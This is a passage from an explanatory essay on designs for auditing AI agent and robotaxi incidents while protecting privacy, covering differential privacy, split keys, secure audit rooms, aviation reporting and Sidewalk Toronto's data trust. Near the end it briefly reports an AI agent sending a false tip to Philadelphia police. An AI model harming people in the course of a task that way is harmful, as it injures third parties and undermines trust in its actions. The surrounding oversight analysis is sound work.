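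Errors were hard to catch because nobody could compare the groups with the original conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. The researchers also had to rely on Anthropic to run the analysis on the right data.

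Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who attacked Clio's results for two weeks and could not identify any users. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio and recovered a target's medical history from up to 65% of artificial medical conversations. Anthropic considers that kind of attack too difficult to be worth an attacker's effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. They have the better argument when medical secrets are at risk, because a company cannot take back a published summary.

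### Differential privacy

Even simple totals can reveal information about one person. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium. The system hides the last category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. It guarantees that any published result is almost as likely whether or not a particular person's data is included:

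Pr(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without the person)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. A smaller value of ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. For a count, a common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. GovTech Singapore's *Applying Differential Privacy* gives its width as the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε.

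Suppose a robotaxi company wants to publish how many riders visited a clinic last month, and the true number is 100. A neighbour who can already identify 99 of them wants to know whether you were the other one. The exact figure would reveal the answer. If the company counts each rider once and sets ε at 1, the noise has a width of 1, and the company might publish 98 or 101, from which the neighbour learns only a little.

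| ε | Width of the noise | 95% of published counts are within | A neighbour who began 50% sure can become at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 of the true count | 52.5% sure |
| 1 | 1 | 3 of the true count | 73% sure |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 of the true count | 99.3% sure |

The protection weakens with each question the company answers about the same riders. If it answers five with ε at 1 each time, the total ε is 5, and the guarantee drops to the one in the bottom row of the table. If it counts trips instead of riders and one person might have taken ten, it needs ten times as much noise to give that person the same protection.

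Noise of this size hardly affects large comparisons. If a hiring agent interviews 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, shifting each number by three still leaves an obvious gap. But a rejected woman could not use the figures to find out why the agent rejected her. A noisy count also could not show whether a robotaxi hit a pedestrian on a particular street, because the noise can easily turn a one into a zero or a four. The method is designed to hide what any one person's data contributed, but crash investigators need that person's data as evidence.

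*Urania* (2025) describes a system that produces summaries like Clio's with a formal guarantee of this kind. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers each conversation separately, so someone who discussed the same illness in 50 conversations has much weaker protection.

Noise protects only what the company publishes. The exact records may still be on its servers, where an employee, a thief or the police could read them. Google has tried to prevent this for its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the system. If users have agreed, their phones encrypt some transcripts and attach a list of permitted processing steps. A separate service releases the decryption key only to those steps. The service and the processing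 both run inside a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to inspect. A small AI model there sorts the transcripts by topic, and only noisy totals come out, with ε set to 1 for each user.

Google has published the code, so outsiders can check what the system does with the data. This should stop a curious employee from using the system to read transcripts. The protection still depends on the hardware, and Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses.

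### Keeping little and holding what matters

The simplest design for incident records is to overwrite ordinary recordings quickly and preserve only the relevant minutes. A robotaxi might delete its video after seven days unless a crash, hard braking or a complaint triggers a hold. If a car drives 12 hours a day and each hold preserves two minutes, one hold a week keeps about 0.04% of its footage, leaving very little for anyone who later wants to trace a pedestrian through the city.

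The car may not detect its own near misses, so people outside the company need to be able to make it preserve a recording. The company would have to do so before deciding whether their complaint had merit. It would also have to file a digital fingerprint of the recording with a regulator, so that it could not replace the file undetected. The law would have to limit the area and time that one request can cover. Otherwise the police could cite an investigation to have a whole city's video preserved for a month.

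Storing records on the device also prevents mass searches. When Google moved location histories to users' phones, police could no longer ask it to search everyone's movements at once and would have to obtain each phone. The same approach suits a private car, but whoever has the car can also destroy the evidence. For a robotaxi it achieves much less, because the operator owns both the server and the car.

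### Splitting the key

An operator can encrypt a recording and divide the key among several organisations so that none can open it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published an elegant way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 42. The software picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line y = 42 + 7x. It then gives one point on the line to each of three organisations:

- The operator gets x = 1, y = 49.
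- The regulator gets x = 2, y = 56.
- A court gets x = 3, y = 63.

Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses x = 0 at 42. One point alone doesn't help, because a line through it could cross x = 0 at any number. Real systems use very large keys, and they use arithmetic with remainders so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

With this arrangement, neither the regulator nor the operator's staff can browse the recordings alone. The operator can't block an investigation either, since the regulator and the court can open the file together without the operator's help. They can only do this if the file still exists, so someone other than the operator should keep an encrypted copy. The software also has to destroy the original key after dividing it, or the operator could keep that key and open the file alone.

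Each recording needs its own key, so that unlocking the record of one crash doesn't unlock a year of trips. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly use a separate key for every action an AI agent takes, so an auditor investigating three actions out of 1,000 receives three keys. However, all the keys for a batch of actions come from a single batch key, and a court that forced the operator to surrender that key could read the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that the design works only when the auditor agrees to less than full access.

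Splitting the key fails if the holders collude or a government can order all of them to cooperate. Giving one share to an organisation in another country would make this harder, but it would also slow investigations.

### Secure rooms for auditors

Somebody eventually has to read the record of a serious incident. An auditor can do this in a secure environment without removing the records, while the system keeps a tamper-evident log of everything the auditor opens. The auditor can take away only findings that someone has checked for private details. Medical researchers and statistics agencies have worked this way for many years.

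This design is the best of the technical designs for work that needs both detail and scale, such as checking whether an agent's mistake was a one-off. An auditor could read the original messages from one incident, then search millions of other messages for similar cases without seeing them. The design prevents the auditor from taking a copy of the database, but the auditor could still remember names from the messages they read.

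The operator could still load an incomplete set of records. Anthropic did this by accident when it overlooked a set of transcripts in its own search for break-ins. If the operator had already given a regulator the log's root and entry count, the auditor could check that no log entries were missing. The checks are also slow. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers began in February 2026 and produced its first published results in August, and the company found it slow and expensive to run. That pace is acceptable for research but far too slow when an agent is still causing harm.

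### How airlines share their mistakes

Technical designs can't make an operator look for its own failures or report them. American aviation has dealt with this better than most industries by promising not to punish people for much of what they reveal.

Many airlines run a voluntary programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. Aircraft record hundreds of measurements on every flight, and the airline's software flags events such as a landing approach that was too fast. Analysts normally work without the pilots' names. If they need to know why something happened, a "gatekeeper", usually from the pilots' union, can identify the crew and talk to them in confidence. The airline shares combined results with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which promises not to use data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its staff.

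Pilots and mechanics can also report their own mistakes. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report and usually recommends a correction, such as more training. NASA has run a separate reporting system since 1976. It removes names before publishing reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

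The protection has limits. The FAA can still use flight data from the quality programme to punish criminal or deliberate acts. The Action Program also excludes intentional disregard for safety, drug and alcohol use, and deliberate lies. NASA's system does not protect reports about accidents or crimes. After a crash, federal investigators can take the aircraft's recorders whether or not the airline belongs to any programme. Victims can sue, and courts have disagreed about whether an airline must hand over its employees' reports.

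Because the promise is limited, companies can't use it to conceal a disaster. The promise is also fragile. American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union failed to agree on protection from discipline, and it took months to revive.

Carmakers have copied part of the model. In a partnership called PARTS, they send vehicle data to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that has also run the airlines' pooled database. MITRE combines the data with police crash reports and publishes results for the industry as a whole. MITRE found that automatic emergency braking roughly halved the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front. The published results are very useful for deciding whether the technology works, but a family could not use them to find out why one car failed to brake.

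A similar scheme for AI companies could cover near misses and unintended actions by agents, and exclude concealment, deliberate violations and serious harm. It would not have protected Cruise for omitting the dragging from its reports. But it would do little about incidents a company hasn't noticed. Anthropic took much longer to find the false tip to Philadelphia police than to report it, so fear of punishment can explain only a small part of the delay.

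Airlines also have advantages that AI companies lack. Pilots risk dying in the crashes they fail to prevent, their unions can defend the rules, and flight data contains almost no information about passengers. An AI agent's log contains much of what its users wrote, and those users have no union to appoint a gatekeeper.

### Sidewalk Toronto's data trust

A data trust is meant to fill that gap by having an independent body decide how others may use people's data. The best-known attempt was in Toronto. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won the right to plan a neighbourhood on 12 acres of the waterfront, with sensors to manage traffic, energy and waste. Residents and visitors would have had no practical way to avoid the sensors.

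After months of criticism, Sidewalk proposed a trust in October 2018. Any organisation that wanted to collect "urban data", meaning data from streets, parks and some buildings, would explain its purpose and the risks. The trust would then approve or reject the plan. Data with names and other identifying details removed would normally be open to everyone, so Sidewalk would get no special access.

The proposal almost immediately lost the support of Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising Sidewalk. She wanted every sensor to strip out identifying details at the moment of collection. She resigned after Sidewalk promised to do so itself but said it could not force other companies to, and would leave that to the trust.

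Critics also objected that a private company was designing the body that would regulate it. "Urban data" was Sidewalk's own term, with no basis in Canadian law, and it mixed personal information with harmless readings such as air temperature. Despite its name, the body would not have been a legal trust with trustees who owed a duty to residents. Organisations could keep custody of the data they collected, and it was unclear how the trust would punish those that broke their promises. In September 2019, Ontario's privacy commissioner warned that the plan lacked adequate independent oversight.

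Sidewalk abandoned the trust the following month and agreed to work under existing privacy law and rules set by public authorities. It cancelled the project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty from the pandemic, so the dispute over data was probably not the only cause.

Data trusts may still work despite this failure. A trust created by law, with its own budget and the power to inspect and fine, would have met most of the objections. It might also do better with a narrower job, such as holding one share of a split key or acting as gatekeeper for an AI company's users. But a trust that stored everyone's data itself would be an attractive target for thieves and governments.

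### Comparing the designs

| Design | Investigating one incident | Spotting patterns | Preventing the tracking of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log with an outside root | Exposes later edits, but not false or missing entries | Stops the operator quietly dropping awkward cases | No help unless the contents are encrypted |
| Second, independent record | Very good | Good, if it covers enough cases | Can make tracking easier |
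| Clio and similar summaries | Poor | Very good for common behaviour | Good, but with no guarantee |
| Differentially private counts | None | Very good for large groups | Very good for published figures only |
| Short retention with incident holds | Good, if someone asks in time | Poor for rare faults | Very good for past movements |
| Storage on the device | Good, if the device survives | Poor, unless devices report totals | Good, if the person being recorded owns the device |
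| Split keys | Good | Slow, since each file needs its own key | Good, unless the holders collude |
| Secure environment | Very good | Very good | Good, if someone checks what leaves |
| Protected reporting, as in aviation | Good for learning, poor for assigning blame | Very good | Good, if names come off early |
| Data trust | Depends on its legal powers | Depends on its legal powers | Depends on its legal powers |

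The designs work much better together. A robotaxi company could encrypt each trip under its own split key, send a root to the regulator every hour, and delete the video after a week. It would publish noisy counts of hard braking by software version. After a complaint, it would keep two minutes of video, which the regulator and a court could open in a secure environment. This requires no new invention, but a company would have little reason to pay for it unless a law required it.

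Two problems would remain. If the car didn't detect a near miss and the pedestrian didn't notice it, the recording would be gone in a week. And a government that controlled the regulator, the courts and the company could open the remaining records or order the company to stop deleting data.
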